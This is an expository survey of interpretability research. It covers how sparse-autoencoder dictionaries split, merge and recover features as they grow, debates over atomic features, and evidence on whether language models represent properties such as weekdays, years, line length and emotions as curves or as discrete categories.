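Bricken and colleagues first described splitting in their small language model. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent seemed to fire on all base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three that together covered about the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

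These divisions matched differences in what the model predicted. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another, and the digit latent raised the probability of digits much less than the letter latent did. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" more likely, while a narrower latent in the largest of the three dictionaries, for "the" in writing about machine learning, made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

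Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would form clusters with similar vectors, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, a small dictionary summarises a large one, so dictionary size is less of a concern. But as the dictionary grew, some latents merged while others split, so they did not form a neat tree.

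The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet showed splitting on a larger scale. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a "San Francisco" latent in a dictionary of about 1 million became two latents at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. A larger dictionary can also add new concepts. The larger dictionaries had latents for earthquakes that had no close match in the smallest one.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. A dictionary with *n* latents in use had roughly an even chance of including a concept that occurred once in *n* tokens, so it would need about a billion to have the same chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

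### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary would list the true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They used eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionary sizes ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

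1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar vector in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel, and otherwise a reconstruction latent.
2. They added the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time and measured the reconstruction error.
3. They linked each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that it resembled, and exchanged each linked group as a whole. After the last exchange, only the larger dictionary remained.

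The exchange is necessary because duplicate latents increase the reconstruction error. Suppose both dictionaries have a latent along the unit vector *d*, and a text produces the activation *d*. Either latent can reconstruct it alone, but together they produce 2*d*, which raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compare a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 1,536. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents were novel, and 628 of these reduced the smaller dictionary's error when added alone. Adding all 657 reduced the error by almost 10%. One novel latent fired on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, fired on words such as "suggest" and "note".

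Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 increased the error, as duplicates should, but 281 reduced it. The threshold therefore separates the two groups imperfectly, and Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary. For two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4. Still, differences between training runs can't explain most of the novel latents. In a comparison of two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other, compared with 57% here.

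Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. This is compatible with a canonical set of features, since a short dictionary would omit some features if the full list were long. The reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with a canonical set. Some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". The larger dictionary seemed to be combining concepts that the smaller one had kept separate.

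### Taking latents apart

To see whether large dictionaries consist of such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent vectors of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE was trained to rebuild each vector from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four on average.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's vector with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction worsened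 only slightly.

Leask and colleagues then gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the wrong options were random latents, so the test shows that the meta-latents were relevant but not that they were enough to identify a latent among similar ones. For example, "scientist", "famous" and "German" distinguish Einstein from rugby but not from Max Planck.

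The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' vectors, and the other 45% may contain what is specific to each latent. Suppose each scientist's latent had a vector made of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one shared by all scientists and one unique to that person. A "scientist" meta-latent would explain half of each vector's squared length. The "Einstein" latent would not be atomic, but the network would still have a feature for Einstein.

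Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their probing results support this advice, because the effect of dictionary size varied across the eight datasets on which they probed for concepts with a single latent. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all, and they acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

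### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that much of this instability is compatible with a fixed set of true features. They assume an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a weighted sum of at most *K* vectors from a list of *M*, with no negative weights. They call these *M* vectors atoms, and also assume that no combination of up to 2*K* atoms comes close to cancelling out. From these assumptions, they prove three theorems.

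The uniqueness theorem assumes that the inputs cover every combination of *K* atoms, with freely varying strengths. As in the theorem Song and colleagues used, only one dictionary with *M* latents and at most *K* active at a time can then rebuild every activation exactly. The new theorem also covers other dictionary sizes. No dictionary can rebuild every activation using fewer than *K* latents at a time, and any dictionary with fewer than *M* latents must sometimes use at least 2*K*.

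By assuming that strengths vary, the theorem excludes the combined dictionary from the example of three colours and three shapes. That dictionary's nine latents could represent each object with one active latent instead of two because every colour and shape had a strength of 1. If an object has "red" at 0.9 and "square" at 0.4, its activation is 0.9*r* + 0.4*s*, and a "red square" latent along *r* + *s* can't produce unequal amounts of *r* and *s*.

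Requiring every combination of concepts to occur also excludes strictly nested concepts, because there would have to be examples of dogs that aren't animals. Nor does it make the atoms the only possible description, since a dictionary with all the atoms and some extra combined latents can also reconstruct everything with at most *K* active.

The recovery principle covers dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms, which is probably the usual situation. It says that such a dictionary will include the most common atoms. More exactly, a dictionary of *m* latents recovers an atom if

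how often the atom is active ≥ C × (the combined frequency of all atoms after the *m* most common)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. The proof requires that no atom always accompanies another, that strengths are spread over their whole range, that the autoencoder uses the correct *K*, and that its error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible.

The guarantee is weak. Suppose the *i*-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*². The combined frequency of everything after the *m*-th is then proportional to about 1/*m*, so the theorem covers atoms up to

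i = √(m/C)

Even if C were only 1, the guarantee would cover just the 64 most common atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and the 362 most common for one of 131,072. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, trained autoencoders recovered a much larger share of atoms than this.

Other simulations have been less successful. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 autoencoders recovered all 256 known features, and only 44 recovered any. Recovery required a cosine similarity of 0.95, a strict threshold, but the typical best match was far below it. Dictionary size had the largest effect. The recovery principle describes dictionaries that come close to the lowest possible error, but it does not establish whether training finds one.

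The third theorem extends recovery to nested concepts. It assumes that atoms come in families of one parent and two children, and that whenever the parent is active, exactly one child is too. If the family is common enough, the dictionary has one latent that fires when the parent is present and one for each child. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the dictionary recovers the atoms' vectors, because a child's vector can have some of the parent's subtracted from it without changing when either latent fires.

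This appears to rule out absorption, in which the "animal" latent stops firing on dogs. It does so through another assumption about strengths. Consider a dictionary with one latent along *a* and a "dog" latent along *a* + *d*. It can rebuild a text with more "animal" than "dog":

0.9a + 0.4d = 0.4(a + d) + 0.5a

It can't rebuild one with more "dog" than "animal":

0.4a + 0.9d = 0.9(a + d) − 0.5a

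because latents can't have negative activations. Peng and colleagues assume that texts of the latter kind exist. If "dog" were never stronger than "animal", absorption would remain possible at no cost in reconstruction. They completed the proofs with the help of AI and verified them by computer, so any doubt about the theory concerns whether real networks meet its assumptions.

*C²R* (2026) shows why the usual training objective doesn't stop a broad feature from splitting. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on each of four texts. One latent can cover all four, or two latents can cover two each. Either way, one latent is active per text and the total activation is 4, so neither a TopK limit nor the usual penalty on total activation favors the single latent. *C²R* proposes a penalty computed across texts, which takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations and adds the results.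 This penalty is lower for the single latent (√4 = 2) than for the split pair (√2 + √2 ≈ 2.83). The recovery principle does not change the objective and relies on the variety of the data instead.

### Testing the predictions

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, that dictionaries trained on different data will share latents, and that sufficiently large dictionaries will contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly so that search systems can compare texts. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million embeddings, at nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents.

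In the first test, a latent counted as persistent if its vector had a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary at the usual threshold of 0.7. Some of the Gemini dictionaries were also retrained with a new random seed.

| Dictionary size | Persisting at all larger sizes, Gemini | Persisting at all larger sizes, Nemotron | Found again at the same size with a new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
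| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents at 4,096 persisted, which is the paper's main figure and the highest of the three sizes. At 32,768, changing only the seed loses almost as many latents as growing the dictionary does, so growth may cause little of the loss. At 512, nearly every latent survives a new seed but only about 59% survive growth, so many latents in the smallest dictionary are reproducible but specific to its size.

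Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a random persistent latent was more common than a random non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, along with many more narrow ones. In ordinary clustering, by contrast, which assigns each text to one group, the groups became steadily smaller as their number grew.

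The second test compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five mixtures of data. Any two dictionaries shared 26–59% of their vectors. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions had matches across mixtures, but this is a weak baseline because principal components are known to depend heavily on the data. Some of the mixtures also overlapped, though even pairs with no dataset in common shared latents, mostly ones that occurred frequently in both.

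The third test used concepts with known parents: 26 first letters of words and 216 two-letter beginnings; six continents and 87 countries; and the classification of living things from kingdom down to genus. For each category, the researchers chose the latent that identified it best on half the examples and computed that latent's F1 on the other half. The average score was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level, for parents and children alike.

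In one part of this test, no dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent when the researchers embedded only the city's name, so they embedded a question asking which continent the city is in. An embedding model may represent a broad category only when the text makes it relevant.

One can also look for hierarchies without labels, by finding pairs of latents in which the broader one usually fires when the narrower one does. The largest Gemini dictionary contained 114,762 such pairs, including chains from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane" and from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns". These pairs are good evidence that broad latents can coexist with narrow ones. They don't rule out absorption, because a "Food" latent that failed to fire on a quarter of the texts about potatoes could still form a pair with "Potatoes".

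### Why the letter "a" disappears and returns

If true features are stable, the splitting that others have seen needs an explanation. Peng and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries learn "molecules", latents whose vectors are sums of several atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet is either a cat or a dog. With one latent for this family, the best choice is a mixture of all three atoms, which fires on every pet. With two, the best choice is "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent, so the "pet" latent can again fire on every pet.

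This pattern appeared with the first letters of words. At each dictionary size, recall on words with particular second letters was measured for the Gemini latent that best detected words beginning with "a".

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a dictionary size of 2,048, separate latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as" in place of the general "a" latent. Each of their vectors combined a two-letter beginning with some of the general "a" direction. At 131,072, the general latent again covered nearly everything beginning with "a", so its F1 score fell and then rose as the dictionary grew.

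But the number of active latents also grew with dictionary size. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 in dictionaries of up to 4,096, 64 in those of up to 32,768, and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the U shape disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly result from allowing too few active latents.

The two sizes with the best recovery in the third test were also the only two with 128 active latents, so the U shape is weak evidence that size alone brings a parent back. This doesn't contradict the theory, which requires a suitable sparsity. But it means that someone who has lost an "animal" latent might recover it by allowing more active latents, without training a larger dictionary. Allowing more may also reduce the share of latents that are persistent. In the Gemini dictionary of 4,096, that share fell from 72.6% to 58.7% with 128 active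 latents, although some of the larger dictionaries in the comparison still had the lower limit of 64.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both studies found that larger dictionaries contain concepts that smaller ones miss, and that some latents mix several concepts. Their conclusions differ on whether this mixing persists in large dictionaries or disappears when there are enough latents and enough of them are active. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Peng and colleagues by early December 2026, and the experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to settle the question.

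| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One per token, inside GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B | One per text, from two embedding models |
| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304 for GPT-2 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Active latents | 35 to 44 on average for GPT-2 | 32, rising to 128 |
| How training keeps them few | Penalty on total activation for GPT-2 | Fixed limit (TopK) |
| An atomic unit is | One that doesn't divide into smaller meaningful parts | One of the vectors in the most economical exact dictionary |

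Sparsity may explain much of the disagreement. While the GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. If the network has separate features for "Einstein", "scientist" and "German", keeping so few latents active favors merging them. Bussmann and Leask built a dictionary of 10,485 latents by collecting the dissimilar ones from dictionaries of several sizes. On average, about 110 were active, compared with 44 in an ordinary dictionary of 12,288, which suggests that keeping latents from several levels of detail requires more active latents.

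The penalty on total activation could still cause mixing when many latents are allowed to be active, because it favours combined latents regardless of how many others are firing. A TopK limit stops favouring them once K is large enough for the separate latents to fire together.

Both groups also express the latents of one dictionary as sums of vectors from another, but in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues divide a large dictionary's latents into units that resemble a small dictionary's. Peng and colleagues divide a small dictionary's latents into those of their largest dictionary, which they use as stand-ins for atoms. For example, a latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 fired on mentions of "transform" and on a question about Autobots. They described its vector as a sum of 17 vectors from the largest dictionary, including ones for the word "transform", the Transformers films and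 toys, and electrical transformers. If vectors can be divided in both directions, we can't tell from division alone which dictionary contains the basic units.

Knowing which latents fire together is more informative. If the "scientist" and "German" latents fire along with "Einstein" on a text that mentions him, the "Einstein" latent can represent what is specific to the man, and may be an atom in the sense of Peng and colleagues. If "Einstein" fires alone, its vector also has to represent that he was a scientist and German, so the latent is a molecule. Pairs such as "Jazz" and "John Coltrane" show that narrow and broad latents often fire together in the largest Gemini dictionary. The meta-SAE results concern only vectors, so they don't show how often this happens in GPT-2.

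Results on embedding models may not carry over to the inside of a language model. An embedding summarises a finished text for comparison with others, whereas an activation in GPT-2 belongs to one token and is used in the computations of later layers. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. An earlier version of their work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also used two large embedding models. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* studies language models from the Gemma and Llama families and reports units that are both accurate and stable. But it defines atoms in its own way and finds that ordinary learned features don't fully qualify, so it supports the idea of atoms more than the idea that scaling up standard autoencoders will find them.

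The first-letter experiments come closest to a direct comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew, whereas in the Gemini embeddings the general "a" latent recovered at the largest size. These results may be compatible, because a recall of 95% on words beginning with "ab" still misses one word in twenty. If the missed words are common ones with their own latents, as "short" was in Gemma, then absorption has become rarer but has not disappeared.

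A better test would train TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of one language model, varying the dictionary size and the number of active latents separately, with several seeds for each combination. The earlier estimate of about 200 active latents for Gemma 2 2B suggests a range to cover. Researchers could then measure whether broad latents fire on the narrow cases and how much of each latent's vector a meta-SAE can explain. If the atomic theory is right and enough latents are active, broad latents should persist as the dictionary grows, and the vectors of related latents should overlap less. If vectors kept dividing into the same meaningful parts at every setting, and narrow latents kept replacing broad ones, the case for Leask and colleagues' doubts would be much stronger.

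The test should also include interventions, because a tidy dictionary could still differ from the units the model uses. If the "animal" and "dog" features both fire on a text about a dog, switching off "animal" should weaken the model's predictions about animals in general but leave its predictions about dogs mostly intact.

Some of the advice about dictionary size would still hold even if the atomic theory clearly succeeded, because both the recovery principle and the results from Claude 3 Sonnet imply that a dictionary learns common concepts first. A latent for "animal" might appear at almost any dictionary size, given enough active latents, while a latent for a rarely mentioned London borough may require a larger dictionary than anyone has trained.

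## How can a graded property be told apart from separate categories?

English divides temperature into "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot". A network might store temperature in a few categories like these, or as a quantity with no divisions. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a probe with a single cutoff, because the probe splits temperatures into categories wherever they put the cutoff. They can get better evidence by recording activations for many temperatures and examining the shape the activations form and the gaps between them.

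### Length along a direction or position on a curve

If an activation's length along a "temperature" direction stands for how strongly temperature figures in a text, the network has to store how hot the thing is in some other way. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire points out that such a quantity may lie on a curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write a feature's contribution to an activation as

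ρ v(z)

For temperature, *z* is how hot the thing is, *v*(*z*) is a vector of length 1 that depends on *z*, and ρ is how strongly the text involves temperature. An ordinary direction is the special case in which *v*(*z*) is the same for every *z*.

As *z* rises, *v*(*z*) traces a curve, which is a simple manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks straight or flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, the angle, gives a position on it, even though it takes a two-dimensional plane to contain it. Real activations are noisy, so they can only lie near such a shape. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope.

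There are two reasons why a network might bend a scale that could have been straight. One is that later layers can read more from a curve. If temperature *t* lies along a fixed direction *u*, any linear reading of it has the form

w · (t u) = t (w · u)

which can only rise or only fall as *t* rises. No linear reading peaks at "warm". If temperatures instead run from cold to hot around half a circle, with positions (cos θ, sin θ), the second coordinate is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Modell and colleagues generalise this point: each extra dimension that the curve bends through lets linear readings express a richer set of functions of *z*.

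The other reason for using a curve is that many values are hard to keep apart on a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that has to tell apart 150 values. On a straight line, neighbouring values must be some minimum distance apart, so the largest value needs a very long vector. Networks also rescale activations to a standard length before many computations, which pushes the values at the far end of the line closer together. On a curve, all 150 vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart.

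### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose a network places the months evenly around a circle, 30 degrees apart. The cosine similarity of two months is then the cosine of the angle between them:

| Months apart | Example | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January and February | 0.87 |
| 2 | January and March | 0.50 |
| 3 | January and April | 0 |
| 6 | January and July | −1 |

At the usual threshold of 0.7 for matching latents, January matches February and February matches March, but January doesn't match March. Being the same feature should be a transitive relation, and matching isn't transitive here, so it can't sort the months into distinct features.

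No similarity threshold groups the months into four seasons. Above 0.87, no month matches any other, so there are twelve features. At 0.87 or below, following the matches from month to month joins all twelve into one feature, even though January and July point in opposite directions. Even the twelve features depend on the year being divided into twelve named months. With 365 dates on the same circle, neighbouring dates have a similarity of 0.9999, and at a threshold of 0.7 each date matches the 46 dates before it and the 46 after it.

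Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used this chaining in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. One of their methods linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected chain as one group. They then rebuilt the activations from each group alone and examined their shape. In GPT-2, the groups included circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured intensity and set the circle's radius. The full shape was therefore closer to a cone, with ρ as the distance from its tip and *z* as the angle.

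### One two-dimensional feature or two simple ones?

A flat cloud of points may just be two one-dimensional features plotted together. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits in either of two ways:

- Its two coordinates are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are their example.
- It consists of parts that are never active together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Their example is a separate direction for each breed of dog.

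Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so two indices measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) across all rotations. It is 0 if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around any one straight line. The band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from it.

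A circle scores well on both measures. Knowing one coordinate of a point on a circle leaves only two possible values for the other, and rotating the axes doesn't change this, so the mutual information stays high. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the best band captures about 22% of them. In a cross formed by two equally common features that are never active together, a band along one arm captures at least half of the points.

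Seven tight clumps at the corners of a heptagon would score almost as well as the full circle, because the best band captures two of the seven, or 29%. The two measures therefore help decide whether the weekdays form one feature or several, but not whether that feature is graded. Engels and colleagues note that their definition doesn't require continuity.

They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on the two measures combined. The circle for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups and don't know why. Such features may be rare, they may have more than two dimensions, or the search may have missed them.

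### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

In these plots, the activations for days and months form clusters at the corners of a polygon, with no activations between neighbouring clusters. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the weekdays form seven clusters in a rough circle. The circle shows that the days have an order, but separate categories can also have an order, so the circle does not establish that the property is graded.

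The clumps may appear only because the inputs contained just seven day names. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activations in the plane they had found using the day names alone. The "very early" phrase for each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" phrase lay closer to the next.

This supports a graded representation of time, but a blend of two categories could look much the same. The activation for "very late on Monday" might be the sum of a "Monday" vector and a weaker "Tuesday" vector. Such blends lie on the straight line between the two days, not on the circle. Halfway between neighbouring days, the line's distance from the circle's centre is still 90% of the radius, so noise could easily hide the difference.

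To test whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite having both circles, so having the circles does not guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

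In Llama and Mistral, they then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activation. They also tried positions at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the radius. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if *z* is a position rather than a length. But the top answer has to be one of seven names, so it would change in steps whether or not the representation was graded.

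### Years, dates and colours

Properties with more values make a better test. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. If different values have different vectors, and small changes in value produce small changes in the vector, the activations must have the same basic shape as the set of values. Seven separate values give seven separate points, an interval gives an unbroken curve, and a cycle gives a loop.

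If we also assume that cosine similarity falls as the distance between nearby values grows, we can prove that lengths *along* the curve are proportional to distances in the property. Straight-line distances needn't be, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the spacing was uneven, with recent years further apart. Distances along the curve fitted a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers adopted this scale after equal spacing had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

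In an OpenAI embedding model, dates formed a loop whose distances matched the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but their distances fitted less well. The method joins each point to its nearest neighbours, and one false link across a gap can badly distort the measured lengths.

### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed case is how a model tracks the number of characters in the current line, which is not written in any token. A model needs this count to predict text with a fixed line width. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks it, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

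The average activations for the 150 character counts formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² doesn't show that the activations lie along a straight line. Points spread evenly around half a circle, for example, give a linear probe an R² of 0.986.

Along this curve, nearby counts had similar vectors, counts further apart had negative similarities, and counts further apart still had positive ones again. The researchers show that packing many vectors into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours similar produces this rippling pattern. Matching by cosine similarity could therefore pair two distant counts more readily than two moderately close ones.

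Two interventions confirmed that Claude uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace greatly increased prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether Claude predicted a line break, even when only the six-dimensional part was replaced.

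Claude also uses the curve to detect the end of a line. Certain attention heads, the components that compare a token with earlier ones, rotate the curve for the current character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. This raises the maximum similarity between the count and line-width curves from about 0.25 to almost 1. The same rotation works for every line width, and several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

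The exact shape should be interpreted cautiously. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), which studies the same task, fitted an idealised helix to one model's activations over counts from 20 to 300, with an R² of only 0.18. Removing the helix's directions did little harm within the usual range of line widths, though the errors grew as lines became longer.

### Moving along the curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two routes between the same pair of activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged the activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Then they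 moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

Along the curve, probability passed through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight route, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words.

| Property | Match between activation and output distances: curve | Straight line | Departure from normal outputs: curve | Straight line |
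|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The match is a correlation, and the departure adds up how far the outputs stray from their usual curve along the way.

The researchers also worked backwards from the outputs, searching for activations that would move them along their own curve. The resulting path was closer to the activation curve than a straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

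These results are strong evidence that the values are ordered, but weaker evidence that they are graded. The fitted curve passes through the average for Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, so the output would pass through Tuesday even if the days were seven separate categories. A stricter test would fit the curve to only even-numbered ages and check whether the points halfway between them produce the odd-numbered ones.

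The same approach can separate two properties on one surface. In one experiment, the prompt was a random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, and the model's activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the model's horizontal position on the grid but barely changed its vertical position.

Bhalla and colleagues found curved shapes for temperature, age, days and colour in layer 19 of the same model. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, arranged by hue and lightness. Moving from the average for one value to the average for another changed the output gradually, for instance when the model described a temperature in words.

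Networks consist almost entirely of continuous functions, so a small enough step nearly always produces a small change. Whether the change is gradual therefore depends on how it is spread across the interval between two values. Let *s* run from 0 at one value to 1 at the next, and let the probability of the second answer be σ(k(s − 0.5)). With *k* = 4, the probability rises from 12% to 88% over the whole interval. With *k* = 40, it makes the same rise between *s* = 0.45 and *s* = 0.55, and the model behaves as if it had two states.

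### A 3D model that seems to jump

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, report this kind of jump for a clearly continuous property, a point's position. They studied Dora-VAE, a model that compresses three-dimensional objects and rebuilds them, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents on its activations for 53,000 objects. Most latents fired in stripes, each covering one or more regions along an axis, rather than position being stored in three features, one for each axis, as one might expect.

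The researchers then removed single latents in steps of 5% and measured the error in the rebuilt object, repeating this 848,000 times. The error typically followed an S-shaped curve, barely changing at first, then rising quickly and levelling off. The rise was sharper for latents that mattered more. Parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across. Miao and colleagues conclude that the model moves between discrete states. They suggest that training refines a feature's direction mostly when the feature is strongly active, which favours features that are either on or off.

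This evidence has an advantage over the weekday plots, because positions in space have no gaps that could create clumps. But other explanations are possible. Removing a latent moves the activation in a straight line, which may take it off a curve that the activations follow. Wurgaft and colleagues saw similar jumps in a small video model of a car on a hill, where the car's position did lie on a smooth curve. Steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly. Dora-VAE also predicts whether each point in space is inside the object, and a yes-or-no output can turn a gradual internal change into a sudden visible one. Moving its activations along a fitted curve would help decide between these explanations. Miao and colleagues haven't yet tested their account on text or image models.

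### 171 emotions

Emotions have many names and no agreed scale. Irritation shades into anger, and fear overlaps with anxiety. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each emotion, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels it. The researchers averaged each emotion's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral texts. This gave them one vector per emotion.

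Similar emotions had similar vectors, while joy and sadness had negative similarity. The largest component of variation accounted for 26% of the total and correlated with human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is (r = 0.81). The second largest accounted for 15% and correlated with ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is (r = 0.66). Sorting the vectors into ten clusters produced sensible groups, such as one for sadness, grief and melancholy.

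The researchers chose the number of vectors and the number of clusters, so neither shows how many emotion categories Claude has. Subtracting the average across emotions removes whatever they all share, so a broad feature for emotion in general would not show up in any of the vectors. The negative similarity between joy and sadness means that they differ from the average emotion in opposite ways, but their original activations may still have much in common.

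Adding the "blissful" vector to the descriptions of certain activities raised Claude's preference for them by 212 Elo points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These effects don't show that the emotions are separate categories, because vectors taken from 171 points on a continuous surface could also produce them. A more direct test would use stories that move from irritation to rage in small steps and check whether the activations change steadily or jump.

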